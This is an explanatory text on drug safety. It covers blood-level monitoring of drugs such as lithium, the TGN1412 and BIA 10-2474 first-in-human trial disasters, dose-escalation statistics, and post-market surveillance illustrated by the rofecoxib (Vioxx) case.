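The evidence for dosing digoxin, a heart drug, by blood level is only indirect. In a trial published in 1997, 6,800 patients with heart failure received digoxin or placebo, and the drug did not change the overall death rate. A later analysis of the men in the trial found that 30% of those with low digoxin levels died, compared with 36% on placebo and 48% of those with the highest levels. Doctors now aim for lower levels partly because of this result. But nobody had assigned the men to a level, and failing kidneys raise both digoxin levels and the risk of death, so the analysis cannot show that adjusting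 doses by blood level would have prevented deaths.

For epilepsy drugs, researchers have tested monitoring directly. An Italian trial published in 2000 randomly assigned 180 people with newly diagnosed epilepsy to have their doses adjusted by blood level or by symptoms alone. About 60% of each group went a year without seizures, and side effects were equally common. However, few of the patients took phenytoin, the epilepsy drug for which measurement should matter most.

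The evidence for adjusting doses is stronger for the cancer drug methotrexate. In a trial published in 1998, 182 children with leukaemia received either standard doses of chemotherapy or doses adjusted to how fast each child cleared methotrexate and two other drugs. Among children with the most common form of the disease, 76% of those on adjusted doses were still in remission after five years, compared with 66% of those on standard doses.

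### Monitoring in practice

In 2009 Collins and colleagues audited 38 of the UK's mental health trusts, the public bodies that run psychiatric services. Only 30% of the 2,976 patients who had taken lithium for more than a year had received the four blood-level tests a year that NICE then recommended. About half had received enough kidney and thyroid tests, and 7% had no record of any monitoring. Some tests may have been done but not recorded in the notes, because family doctors and psychiatrists often could not see each other's results. Only one trust had a lithium database that sent automatic reminders.

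The figures for family doctors looked much better. The government paid them to meet monitoring targets, and in 2008–09 they reported that 91% of patients had a recent lithium level within range and 97% had recent kidney and thyroid tests. But these targets were looser than NICE's, requiring only one lithium level in six months. Doctors could also exclude patients they considered unsuitable. *Does the quality and outcomes framework reduce psychiatric admissions* notes that this might reflect good care or an attempt to earn more. The payment for lithium levels ended in 2019 because the average practice had fewer than 20 eligible patients. Scotland dropped the whole payment scheme in 2016, and three years later its recorded care was worse than England's on 10 of 16 measures, according to *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*.

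More recent audits are hard to compare because their standards differ. *An Audit of Physical Health and Blood Test Monitoring in Patients* (Hyland, Chinnari and colleagues, 2024) found that 87% of 127 patients in one English trust had their lithium level measured every six months. *Lithium Monitoring Within NHS Forth Valley 2020* (Carbarns, 2022) found that 69% of patients in a Scottish health board had theirs measured on time in 2020, when the pandemic had reduced appointments.

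Laboratory records show that repeat tests often come too early after normal results and too late after high ones. *Serum lithium test requesting across three UK regions* (Parfitt, Duff and colleagues, 2021) covers 46,555 tests from 2012 to 2018. After a result within the normal range, 37% of repeat tests came earlier than the guidelines suggest and 10% came late. After a result between 1.0 and 1.4, nearly two-thirds of repeat tests came more than a week later. About 1% of all results were 1.4 or higher, and hospitals had requested most of those tests, which suggests that some patients were already ill when the high level was found. But hospitals also repeat the test daily in poisoned patients, which inflates their share.

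None of these audits followed patients to find out whether missed tests led to harm. The clearest sign that they did is a safety alert that England's National Patient Safety Agency issued in December 2009, prompted partly by reports of harm and partly by the audit by Collins and colleagues. It required health services to set up proper monitoring systems within about a year. At the American psychiatric hospital that Tillery studied, 2 of 115 patients on lithium needed dialysis for poisoning in one year. After a pharmacist trained the staff, none of the next 52 did, but there would have been about a 40% chance of that result even if the training had changed nothing.

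Quarterly tests would miss some poisonings even if patients attended every one. If a stomach illness halved the rate at which a patient's kidneys remove lithium, and the patient kept taking the same dose, a level of 0.7 would pass 1.2 within about four days. The patient has to recognise the danger and call a doctor, but in the 2009 audit only 45% of people starting lithium had a record of being told the signs of poisoning.

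## TGN1412: first human doses and staged trials

Doctors know roughly which blood levels of lithium help and which harm, partly because earlier patients took too much. A new drug has no such history of use in people, so companies test it in phases, starting with small doses in a few people.

| Phase | Who takes the drug | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usually 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers | Which doses can people tolerate, and how does the body handle the drug? |
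| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work, and at what dose? |
| 3 | Several hundred to about 3,000 patients | Does it work better than a placebo or an existing treatment, and what are its common side effects? |
| 4 | Patients after approval | What did the earlier phases miss? |

### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

In 1938 the United States first required companies to show that a drug was safe, after about 100 people died from taking sulphanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in a poisonous solvent (Breckenridge, 2006, *The Continuing History of the Safety of Medicines*). But a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within a set time, and it could send unapproved drugs to doctors for testing with little supervision.

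Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors also prescribed it for morning sickness. Some 10,000 babies around the world had missing or shortened limbs or other defects because their mothers took it early in pregnancy. In the United States, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey held up the application to sell it because she thought the evidence of safety was inadequate. The American company that applied had already sent tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for supposed trials, and some pregnant women took them.

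Congress responded to thalidomide in October 1962 with the Kefauver–Harris Amendments, which required companies to prove that a drug worked, wait for FDA approval before selling it, and obtain consent from trial participants. In 1963 the FDA wrote rules that divided pre-approval testing into three phases. Requiring proof that a drug worked would not have kept thalidomide off the market, since it was an effective sedative. The closer supervision of trials more directly addressed what had gone wrong in America.

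### Six volunteers in one hour

TGN1412 is an antibody designed to attach to CD28, a receptor on T cells, the white blood cells that direct much of the immune response. T cells normally need a signal through a second receptor before they respond, but TGN1412 can activate them without that signal. TeGenero, a small German company, hoped the drug would treat diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis by multiplying regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system.

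On 13 March 2006 Parexel, a contract research company, gave TGN1412 to people for the first time, in a unit it leased at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six healthy men received the drug and two received a saline placebo. The infusions started 10 minutes apart and lasted three to six minutes each (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006, *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*). The first man to get the drug received it at 8 a.m. and the last at 9 a.m.

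Severe headaches began about an hour after each infusion, and within 95 minutes all six men had back pain. Their blood pressure fell after about four hours. Their T cells had set off a cytokine storm, a flood of the chemical signals that cause inflammation. Eight hours after the infusions, the men's median count of lymphocytes, the group of white cells that includes T cells, had fallen by 97%. The unit's doctors did not have this result while the men were getting worse, because an outside laboratory analysed the blood.

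One man needed a ventilator 12 hours after the dose, and the other five went into intensive care at 16 hours. All six had failing lungs and kidneys. They all survived, though two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16. Breckenridge reports that one man developed gangrene in his extremities.

Since every man was ill within 95 minutes, waiting two hours after the first infusion would probably have limited the injuries to one person. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the volunteers' information sheet said that the doses would be staggered "for practical reasons". The gaps were therefore not meant as a safeguard. The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, had approved the plan. It told the BMJ (*Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design*) that dosing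 everyone within two hours had seemed reasonable because the dose was so much lower than in the animal studies.

TeGenero had considered the possibility of a cytokine storm, and a letter on company letterhead told the ethics committee that the risk was low but did not rule it out. According to the Royal Statistical Society, neither the committee nor the MHRA's medical assessor asked how doctors would manage one. Confidence in the starting dose had therefore weakened the other safeguards too.

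### A margin of 500

TeGenero used the usual method to set its starting dose. Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg of TGN1412 per kilogram of body weight, the highest dose the company tested. Adjusting for body size gives an equivalent human dose of 16 mg/kg, and the standard tenfold safety margin reduces that to 1.6 mg/kg. TeGenero chose an even lower dose of 0.1 mg/kg, 1/500 of the monkeys' dose.

TeGenero calculated its safety margin from a dose that had harmed no monkey, not from an observed point of failure, whereas engineers calculate a boiler's safety factor from the pressure at which they expect it to burst. TeGenero also used the wrong quantity, because what matters for a drug like TGN1412 is the share of receptors it occupies. Sims shows how to estimate that share in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*.

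For a 70 kg man, 0.1 mg/kg is 7 mg. Spread through 2.5 litres of blood plasma, this gives a concentration of 2.8 mg per litre, or 18.7 nanomoles per litre (nM). TGN1412 occupies half of the CD28 receptors at 1.88 nM, so at a concentration *C* it occupies roughly this share:

occupancy = *C* / (*C* + 1.88)

| Dose (mg/kg) | Where the dose comes from | Receptors occupied |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Highest dose in monkeys | More than 99.9% |
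| 0.1 | The 2006 volunteers | 91% |
| 0.005 | Breckenridge's estimate of the lowest active dose | 33% |
| 0.001 | Sims's estimate of the lowest active dose | 9% |

The formula slightly overstates occupancy because it ignores the drug that binding removes from the plasma. The figure for monkeys assumes that their receptors bind the drug as human ones do, and Breckenridge says they do. On these figures, dividing the dose by 500 reduced occupancy by less than a tenth, so the volunteers received close to the maximum possible stimulus on their first dose.

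Sims points out that a starting dose that occupies 90% of receptors can be reasonable for a drug that blocks them, because such a drug may do little until it has blocked most of them. A drug that activates receptors may have a large effect when it occupies only a few.

### Why the monkeys stayed well

In people, most of the cytokines released in response to TGN1412 come from effector memory T cells, which have met an infection before and react quickly to the next one. *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* explains that human T cells of the main type involved keep CD28, the drug's target, when they become effector memory cells, but those of macaque monkeys lose it. The monkeys therefore could not have given a warning, and neither could laboratory rodents, which researchers keep so free of infection that they do not develop these cells.

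TeGenero had also tested the drug on human blood cells and saw no sign of danger. According to *Self-Recognition Sensitizes Mouse and Human Regulatory T Cells*, T cells respond to the drug only when primed by contact with other cells in the body's tissues, and they lose that priming when they circulate in the blood. Researchers later fixed the antibody to a surface before adding human white blood cells, and the cells released large amounts of cytokines (*"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412*). With this test, TeGenero could have detected the danger before giving anyone the drug.

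The explanation may still be incomplete. *Living in LALA land* argues that the drug also needed to attach by its stem (the Fc region) to receptors on other cells, and that researchers have underestimated the importance of this.

There were some grounds for suspicion before the trial. Treated monkeys had moderately higher levels of some cytokines, although none became ill (Attarwala 2010, *TGN1412*). The Royal Statistical Society noted that most T cells carry CD28, so nobody would expect a drug that targets it to act mainly on regulatory T cells. The evidence that TGN1412 did so came from rodents, and the Society thought the failure to investigate this surprising result might be the root cause of the disaster.

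### New rules for the first dose

The British government appointed an expert group led by the immunologist Gordon Duff. Its final report, published in December 2006, said that the animal and laboratory studies "did not predict a safe dose", even though TeGenero had met the regulations. The MHRA's own report did not concede this, according to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* (2006).

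Duff's group recommended basing the first dose on the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the lowest dose expected to have any effect in people. An industry task force had proposed the method. Breckenridge, who chaired the MHRA, put the MABEL for TGN1412 at 0.005 mg/kg, a twentieth of the dose the volunteers received. Sims, a member of the task force, arrived at 0.001 mg/kg, a hundredth of that dose. The estimates differ because a MABEL depends on which effect one counts. The amount of a related mouse antibody needed to make human T cells multiply suggests about 0.003 mg/kg.

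The group also recommended giving the first dose of a higher-risk drug to one person and waiting long enough for any reaction to appear, a practice now called sentinel dosing. For drugs that act on the immune system, it suggested that patients might be better first subjects than healthy volunteers (CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*).

European regulators issued a guideline on first human trials in 2007. Under the current version, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), the first dose for healthy volunteers should normally be lower than the dose expected to have the drug's intended effect. The company must state in advance the largest dose increase between groups and the maximum exposure it will allow. It must also set stopping rules, such as halting the trial if one volunteer has a serious reaction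 that the drug may have caused. With these rules already set, nobody has to argue for stopping while a trial is under way.

If later increases are too large, a low first dose may do no more than delay the danger. Sims warns that the doses must eventually reach the range in which the drug acts, and that some drugs act almost like a switch. Suppose, for illustration, that a dose *d* produces a fraction *d*ⁿ / (*d*ⁿ + 1) of the maximum response. With *n* = 1, tripling the dose from one third to 1 raises the response from 25% to 50%. With *n* = 4, the same step raises it from about 1% to 50%, so the previous group would have shown almost no response. Sims suggests splitting a dose over several days, for example 10% on the first day, 30% on the second and 60% on the third.

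TGN1412 later returned to human trials under the name TAB08. *In or out of control* reports that volunteers who took very low doses released interleukin-10, a cytokine that dampens inflammation, and that trials in patients with rheumatoid arthritis followed. TeGenero had wanted this kind of effect. If the company had started at a low enough dose in 2006, it might have found the useful dose before the dangerous one.

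The approach has become common for drugs that stimulate the immune system. *Immunocytokines in cancer*, a 2026 review, recommends it as the main basis for their first doses, though it notes that the result may be conservative. Starting too low adds steps to a trial. If the dose began at 0.001 mg/kg and doubled each time, it would take seven increases to pass 0.1 mg/kg.

### What three people can show

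Cancer researchers often use the 3+3 design to raise doses. They give a dose to three patients and watch for severe side effects, usually for three or four weeks.

1. If none of the three has a severe side effect, the next three patients receive a higher dose.
2. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose. The trial moves up only if none of those three has a severe side effect.
3. If two or more patients at one dose have a severe side effect, the researchers stop raising the dose and usually settle on a lower one.

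Let *p* be the chance that a patient has a severe side effect at a given dose. The trial moves up either when all three patients escape, or when exactly one is harmed and the next three all escape:

P(move up) = (1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² × (1 − *p*)³

| Patients severely harmed at this dose | Chance that the trial moves to a higher one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
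| 50% | 17% |

A dose that severely harms three patients in ten therefore has about an even chance of passing. Patients with advanced cancer may accept such a risk for a drug that might help them, but healthy volunteers get no medical benefit from the drug. The European Medicines Agency considers it inappropriate to look for the highest tolerable dose in healthy volunteers.

Testing one person first is an even cruder check. It reliably detects a harm that affects nearly everyone, such as TGN1412's, but has a 70% chance of missing one that affects 30% of people.

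Larger trials can detect rarer harms. If a harm affects a proportion *p* of patients, the chance that none of *n* patients has it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is called the rule of three. If nobody in a trial of 3,000 people has the harm, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, about 1,000 of a million later users would have it.

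The rule is an approximation that overstates the limit for very small groups. If all six men who received TGN1412 had stayed well, the exact upper limit on the rate of harm at that dose would still have been 39%. TeGenero planned to test 32 people, 24 of them on the drug, and stated in its application to the ethics committee that this number did not come from a formal statistical assessment.

Even 3,000 patients are too few to detect some important harms. The severe liver damage linked to halothane occurred about once in 10,000 anaesthetics, so a trial of that size would have had a 74% chance of including no cases. The rule also assumes that doctors would recognise a single case, which is unlikely when the harm is also a common illness, like the heart attacks linked to the painkiller rofecoxib after its approval.

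### BIA 10-2474

In January 2016 a volunteer died in a phase 1 trial in Rennes, France. He had been taking BIA 10-2474, a drug the Portuguese company Bial had designed to block FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like chemicals. Single doses of up to 100 mg had caused no serious harm. The trial then moved on to repeated doses, and six people who took the drug daily for five or six days had serious adverse events (Mallet, Dubray and Dualé, 2016, *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably*). The man who died had a brain haemorrhage, and doctors found possible brain damage in others in his group.

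The researchers had raised the dose in steps and relied on warning signs that did not appear. Harm from repeated doses can build up even when each dose is safe on its own. If, hypothetically, each dose permanently disabled 20% of the remaining supply of a protein that brain cells need, one dose would leave 80% of it working, but five would leave only 33%. Testing a higher single dose is a poor substitute for testing repeated doses if the body has no time to repair the damage between them.

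American regulators halted trials of all drugs that block FAAH. After investigating for nearly 18 months, American and European regulators concluded that BIA 10-2474 had caused the harm by acting on something other than FAAH. Hundreds of people had taken other FAAH blockers without similar effects, according to *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*. Those trials gave evidence about the safety of blocking FAAH, but they could not show what else a new molecule would do.

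The animal studies had shown some warning signs. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* reports that several animals died as researchers raised the dose to find the highest tolerable one, and that some had poor coordination and weakness even at doses below the toxic range. But animal deaths at very high doses are common in such studies, so Bial could not have determined from the deaths alone which dose would harm people.

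The European Medicines Agency revised its guideline in 2017, and it now covers trials that combine single and repeated doses under one plan. Researchers must review the available results before they start repeated dosing, and must set a maximum duration for every group. The expected exposure from repeated doses should normally not exceed the exposure already reached with single doses. This comparison uses the drug's peak level and the total exposure between doses, so it may miss damage that accumulates over several days. The guideline does list irreversible or long-lasting effects among the reasons for extra caution.

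At a meeting in 2018, regulators and researchers gave mixed accounts of the revision's effects. The MHRA had noticed no change in the applications it received, and it lets companies skip sentinel dosing if they can justify doing so. Germany's regulator regularly objected to plans that left out sentinel dosing (Breithaupt-Grögler, Hardman and colleagues, 2019, *The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline*).

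Serious injuries in first human trials are rare, so it is hard to tell how much the rules have reduced harm. The Royal Statistical Society had to request data under the Freedom of Information Act to find out how risky these trials were. It recommended that the MHRA publish each year the designs of first human trials and the serious harms that occurred in them, which would provide the register of cases needed for a comparison.

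### Slow harms and different patients

TGN1412 injured people within hours and BIA 10-2474 within days, but some drugs take longer to cause harm. Fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, had seemed safe in animals at 100 times the human dose, and a pilot study in 43 patients had found no liver damage after two or four weeks. In the 13th week of a later trial, one patient suddenly developed liver failure. Researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but seven more patients developed severe liver damage. Five of them died and two survived only after liver transplants, as Attarwala recounts.

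The researchers ran short trials before long ones, but the short trials ended before the harm could appear. The damage continued after patients stopped taking fialuridine, probably because the drug had become part of their DNA. Researchers later gave the drug to woodchucks with a similar infection. The animals seemed well for eight weeks and began losing weight around the twelfth. A longer animal study might have revealed the danger, but researchers would have had to know to continue it for three months.

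Test subjects also differ from the people who later take a drug. The men who received TGN1412 were healthy and aged 19 to 34, whereas many people with rheumatoid arthritis are older women. Thalidomide harmed embryos when women took it during about two weeks of early pregnancy, so a trial in young men could have continued for years without revealing the harm. Rats and mice are much less sensitive to this effect than rabbits. Companies still usually exclude pregnant women from trials, so doctors learn most of what they know about a new drug's effects on the fetus after the drug goes on sale.

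## Rofecoxib, hip implants and air bags: surveillance and recalls after sale

Trials before approval can miss serious harm, so regulators keep looking for it through post-market surveillance after a drug goes on sale. If they find it, the maker or the regulator can withdraw the product. FDA approved rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, in May 1999, according to FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib)* (2004). Merck withdrew it more than five years later, on 30 September 2004, after some 20 million Americans had taken it.

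Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-2 makes substances that cause pain and swelling, while COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining and lets platelets, the blood's clotting cells, stick together. Blocking both relieves arthritis but can cause ulcers and bleeding. By one estimate, these complications killed 16,500 Americans a year. Merck designed rofecoxib to block only COX-2 and so spare the stomach.

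### VIGOR and the naproxen explanation

Merck tested this idea in the VIGOR trial, reported in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000). Researchers randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to rofecoxib or naproxen and followed them for a median of nine months. The rofecoxib dose was 50 mg a day, twice the highest dose approved for long-term use. Nobody in the trial could take aspirin, which prevents clots but also irritates the stomach.

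Ulcers, bleeding and similar stomach problems affected 56 patients on rofecoxib, 16 of them severely, and 121 on naproxen, 37 of them severely. But 0.4% of the rofecoxib group had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen group. Bombardier and colleagues described this as a lower rate on naproxen rather than a higher rate on rofecoxib.

VIGOR had no placebo group, so researchers could not tell from its results why patients taking rofecoxib had more heart attacks than those taking naproxen. Drazen (2005), in the New England Journal of Medicine, listed the possibilities: rofecoxib might cause heart attacks, naproxen might prevent them, or the difference might be chance. The known mechanisms gave some support to each of the first two. Platelets use COX-1 to make a substance that promotes clots, and naproxen blocks COX-1, so it could plausibly prevent heart attacks. Rofecoxib leaves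 that substance alone but reduces prostacyclin, which prevents clots, so it could plausibly cause heart attacks. Researchers could not tell from these mechanisms how large either effect was.

The final count was 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen. That difference looks too large to be explained by naproxen protecting the heart. If rofecoxib was harmless, naproxen must have prevented 80% of heart attacks, whereas aspirin prevents perhaps a quarter to a third. Chance is also a poor explanation, because two equally safe drugs would produce a split at least that uneven in only about one in 650 trials.

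The published article left out three of the 20 heart attacks. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen reported in *Expression of Concern* (2005) that at least two of its authors had known about them more than four months before publication. The article had suggested that the danger was concentrated in the 4% of patients who should have been taking aspirin because of earlier heart disease or stroke, but all three missing cases were in the other 96%. Adding them raised the ratio of heart attack rates among those patients from 2.25 to 3.0, though the confidence interval, 0.91 to 12.78, still included 1, meaning no difference.

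The omission misled doctors who read the journal, but the FDA had the full figures, published them in 2001, and added the VIGOR results to the drug's label in April 2002. In the complete data, the benefit and harm were close in number. Compared with the other group, 21 fewer patients on rofecoxib had a severe stomach event and 16 more had a heart attack.

### APPROVe

Merck's APPROVe trial, which ended rofecoxib's sale, tested whether taking the drug for three years would stop bowel polyps from growing back. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) report in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* that 1,287 people took 25 mg a day and 1,299 took a placebo. A committee reviewed every suspected clot without knowing which treatment the person was taking.

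| | Rofecoxib | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a confirmed clotting event | 46 | 26 |
| Events per 100 patient-years | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| Patients with a heart attack | 21 | 9 |
| Deaths from any cause | 10 | 10 |

The rate of clotting events was 1.92 times as high on rofecoxib (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11), or one extra event for about every 140 people who took the drug for a year. The trial had no formal stopping rule, but its safety board recommended ending it about two months early. Merck then withdrew the drug without input from the regulator, according to FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004).

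Topol (2004), in *Failing the Public Health*, complained that researchers had discovered the harm "only by happenstance". This is partly fair, since nobody had run a large trial mainly to measure heart risk. But the APPROVe team had planned from the start to count cardiovascular events, as part of Merck's wider assessment of the drug's safety.

Merck told doctors that the extra risk began only after 18 months of treatment. Many patients had taken rofecoxib for much less time, so the claim mattered a great deal in court. It came from an analysis the researchers had not planned. In 2006 the journal published a correction because they had not used the statistical test they described. Under that test, the change in risk over time was no longer significant. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), which followed patients for at least a year after treatment ended, found that the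 relative risk had not changed substantially over time. The data were compatible with a risk that began early and lasted for a year after the last tablet.

### Could Merck have known sooner?

Jüni, Nartey and colleagues pooled the randomised trials of rofecoxib in the order they finished (*Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, 2004). The trials up to the end of 2000 included 20,742 patients and 52 heart attacks, and the risk of heart attack was 2.3 times as high on rofecoxib (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). They also pooled observational studies of naproxen and found that it reduced heart attacks by about 14%. Even allowing for that effect, the rofecoxib group in VIGOR had more than four times the expected number of heart attacks. They concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

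However, 24 of the 52 heart attacks occurred in VIGOR, so the pooled result did not independently confirm VIGOR's finding. Recalculating after every new trial also makes a false alarm more likely, as adding rules to a control chart does.

Joseph Ross and colleagues used only trials that compared rofecoxib with a placebo, which avoids the dispute over whether naproxen protects the heart. They had individual records for 20,152 people in 30 Merck trials, according to HCPLive's *Vioxx Adverse Events Data*. By December 2000 the rate of clotting events or death was 2.18 times as high on rofecoxib as on placebo, but the confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 5.81. The estimate was 1.35 six months later, on the edge of statistical significance, and 1.43 by September 2004.

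A careful reviewer in early 2001 would therefore have had good reason to worry but could not have been sure how large the danger was. That would have justified a prominent warning and a trial designed to measure heart risk, and arguably a suspension, since other painkillers were available. Merck called Ross's methods flawed, and MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001* notes that Ross and his coauthors had all worked as consultants for people suing the company. Merck said that its earlier trials had shown no excess risk compared with a placebo or with painkillers other than naproxen, and that it had started long trials to find out more.

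### The number of people harmed

Graham, Campen and colleagues, in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), used records from Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health plan. They matched each of 8,143 members who had a heart attack or sudden cardiac death with four others of the same age, sex and region, then compared which painkillers they had been taking. The odds of such an event were 1.59 times as high for people on rofecoxib as for people on celecoxib, another COX-2 drug, and 3.58 times as high for people on rofecoxib doses above 25 mg. They also found that naproxen gave no protection.

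*Rofecoxib caused excess heart disease* (Mayor, 2005) reported an estimate that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Such an estimate multiplies an excess risk by the number of users, so an error in either changes the result proportionally. About 27% of the Kaiser cases were fatal. If the same share of the extra cases were fatal, roughly 24,000 to 38,000 people would have died, but in the APPROVe trial the rofecoxib and placebo groups had equal numbers of deaths.

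In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle the claims of some 47,000 plaintiffs over rofecoxib (Vioxx), without admitting fault, according to WUSF's *Merck to Ante Up $4.85B for Vioxx Settlements* (2007). In 2011 the US Justice Department announced that the company would pay a further $950 million and plead guilty to a misdemeanour over its marketing of the drug. Part of the payment settled civil allegations that Merck had made false statements about the drug's heart safety. Merck's general counsel said the company had acted "responsibly and in good faith", according to Pharmaceutical Processing World's *Merck & Co. to pay $950M to settle Vioxx probe*.

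### Counting reports from doctors

Most surveillance starts when a doctor, pharmacist or patient suspects that a drug has caused harm and reports it to the regulator. Many countries set up systems for these spontaneous reports after thalidomide. Reporting is usually voluntary, and a 2006 review of 37 studies by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. The regulator also doesn't know how many people took the drug without harm, so it cannot calculate how often a reaction occurs.

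British researchers published a way round this in 2001, the proportional reporting ratio. It compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a given reaction with the share among all other drugs' reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator has these reports on file:

| Reports about | Acute liver failure | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new drug | 12 | 988 | 1,000 |
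| All other drugs | 400 | 199,600 | 200,000 |

The ratio is (12 / 1,000) / (400 / 200,000), or 1.2% divided by 0.2%, which is 6. The researchers suggested following up any drug-reaction pair with a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, and a chi-squared value (a measure of how far the counts depart from those expected by chance) of at least 4. Here chi-squared is about 49. When they tried the method on 15 new drugs in the British database, it produced 481 signals, and about 70% were reactions doctors already knew about. That suggests the method detects real effects, though it doesn't show how many it misses.

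Under-reporting would not affect the ratio if doctors under-reported all drugs and reactions equally, but they don't. If a newspaper story about rashes brought in 1,000 extra reports for the new drug, liver failure would fall to 0.6% of the drug's reports and the ratio to 3, although no patient's risk had changed. The ratio also doesn't measure risk, because a drug with very few reports of any kind can have a high ratio for a reaction that almost nobody suffers.

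### Why heart attacks are hard to notice

Suppose that in the same invented database, 5,000 of the 200,000 reports for other drugs mention a heart attack, as do 30 of the 1,000 reports for the new drug. The ratio is 3% divided by 2.5%, or 1.2, which is too low for the regulator to follow up. The drug could still be causing thousands of heart attacks, because few doctors would think to report them.

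Doctors would have found rofecoxib's harm hard to notice in their own patients. At the rates in the APPROVe trial, a doctor with 50 similar patients would expect 0.39 clotting events a year without the drug and 0.75 with it, so even with the drug there is nearly an even chance of seeing none. If one patient did have a heart attack, the doctor would see a person of about 60 with a disease common at that age. Graham's estimate comes to roughly 17,000 to 26,000 extra cases a year, when Americans were having more than a million coronary attacks annually, so national statistics would hardly change.

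A drug's harm is easier to detect when the illness it causes is rare. FDA approved natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, in November 2004. By the end of February 2005 its makers had suspended sales because two patients in a trial had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a brain infection that is usually fatal or disabling. Two cases were enough because the infection is so rare, especially in people without a severely weakened immune system. It turned out to affect about one in 1,000 patients treated with natalizumab in trials, so rofecoxib probably harmed people several times as often.

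Showing that a common illness has become more common requires a large comparison group. Detecting a rise from 0.78% to 1.50% takes about 3,400 people in each group for a year, by the formula for trial size in the section on anaesthesia. APPROVe had about 3,100 patient-years on rofecoxib and 3,300 on placebo. Most trials before approval are much shorter.

### Searching health records

Health insurers and hospitals hold records on millions of patients, including those who came to no harm. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system that could search the records of 100 million people by 2012. The FDA started a pilot in 2009 and launched the full system, called Sentinel, in 2016.

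Each insurer or hospital network keeps its own records and converts them to a common format. FDA sends all of them the same program, which might count heart attacks among people who have just started a new painkiller and among similar people starting an older one. Each organization runs the program and sends back totals, so patients' records stay on its computers. With a million people taking a drug, such a system would collect 3,400 patient-years of data in little more than a day.

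Even in a system this large, the two groups may not be comparable. Doctors may give a new drug to sicker patients, or to those whose stomachs cannot tolerate the old one, and insurance records rarely show who smokes or buys aspirin over the counter. After dabigatran, a drug that prevents clots, went on sale in 2010, FDA received many reports of bleeding. A search through the pilot system found that new users of warfarin, the older alternative, bled at least 1.8 times as often as new users of dabigatran. The reports probably reflected the attention that a new drug attracts. But a later study for FDA of older patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme, adjusted carefully for age and illness and found fewer bleeds in the brain with dabigatran than with warfarin, but 28% more in the stomach and bowel. Records can reveal an effect much faster than a trial, but early analyses may be wrong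 when the effect is modest.

### The delay before withdrawal

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson searched regulators' files, reference books and journals for every medicine withdrawn between 1950 and 2014 for causing harm (*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, 2016). Liver damage was the most common reason, at 18%, and deaths contributed to a quarter of the withdrawals. For each drug, they recorded the year of launch, the first published report of the harm, and the first withdrawal in any country.

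| Median number of years | All 462 products | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 | 4 |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 | 3 |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 | 10 |

Published reports of harm have come sooner after launch in recent decades, but Onakpoya and colleagues found no consistent improvement in how quickly withdrawal followed a report. Rofecoxib, withdrawn four years after the VIGOR results, is close to the typical pattern for newer drugs.

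Part of the apparent improvement in detection comes from how the study selected drugs. A drug launched in 2005 could enter the study only if it had been withdrawn by 2014, so its harm must have come to light within nine years, whereas a drug launched in 1960 had half a century. The six-year delay also reflects more than slowness. The researchers started from drugs that turned out to be harmful and looked back for the first report, but a regulator at the time would have had many similar reports about drugs that turned out to be safe.

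Most decisions rested on weak evidence. In 71% of cases the best available evidence was case reports or similar studies, and only 7% were supported by a randomised trial or a systematic review. The share resting on case reports fell from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched from 2000 to 2008, though the later group has only 26 drugs.

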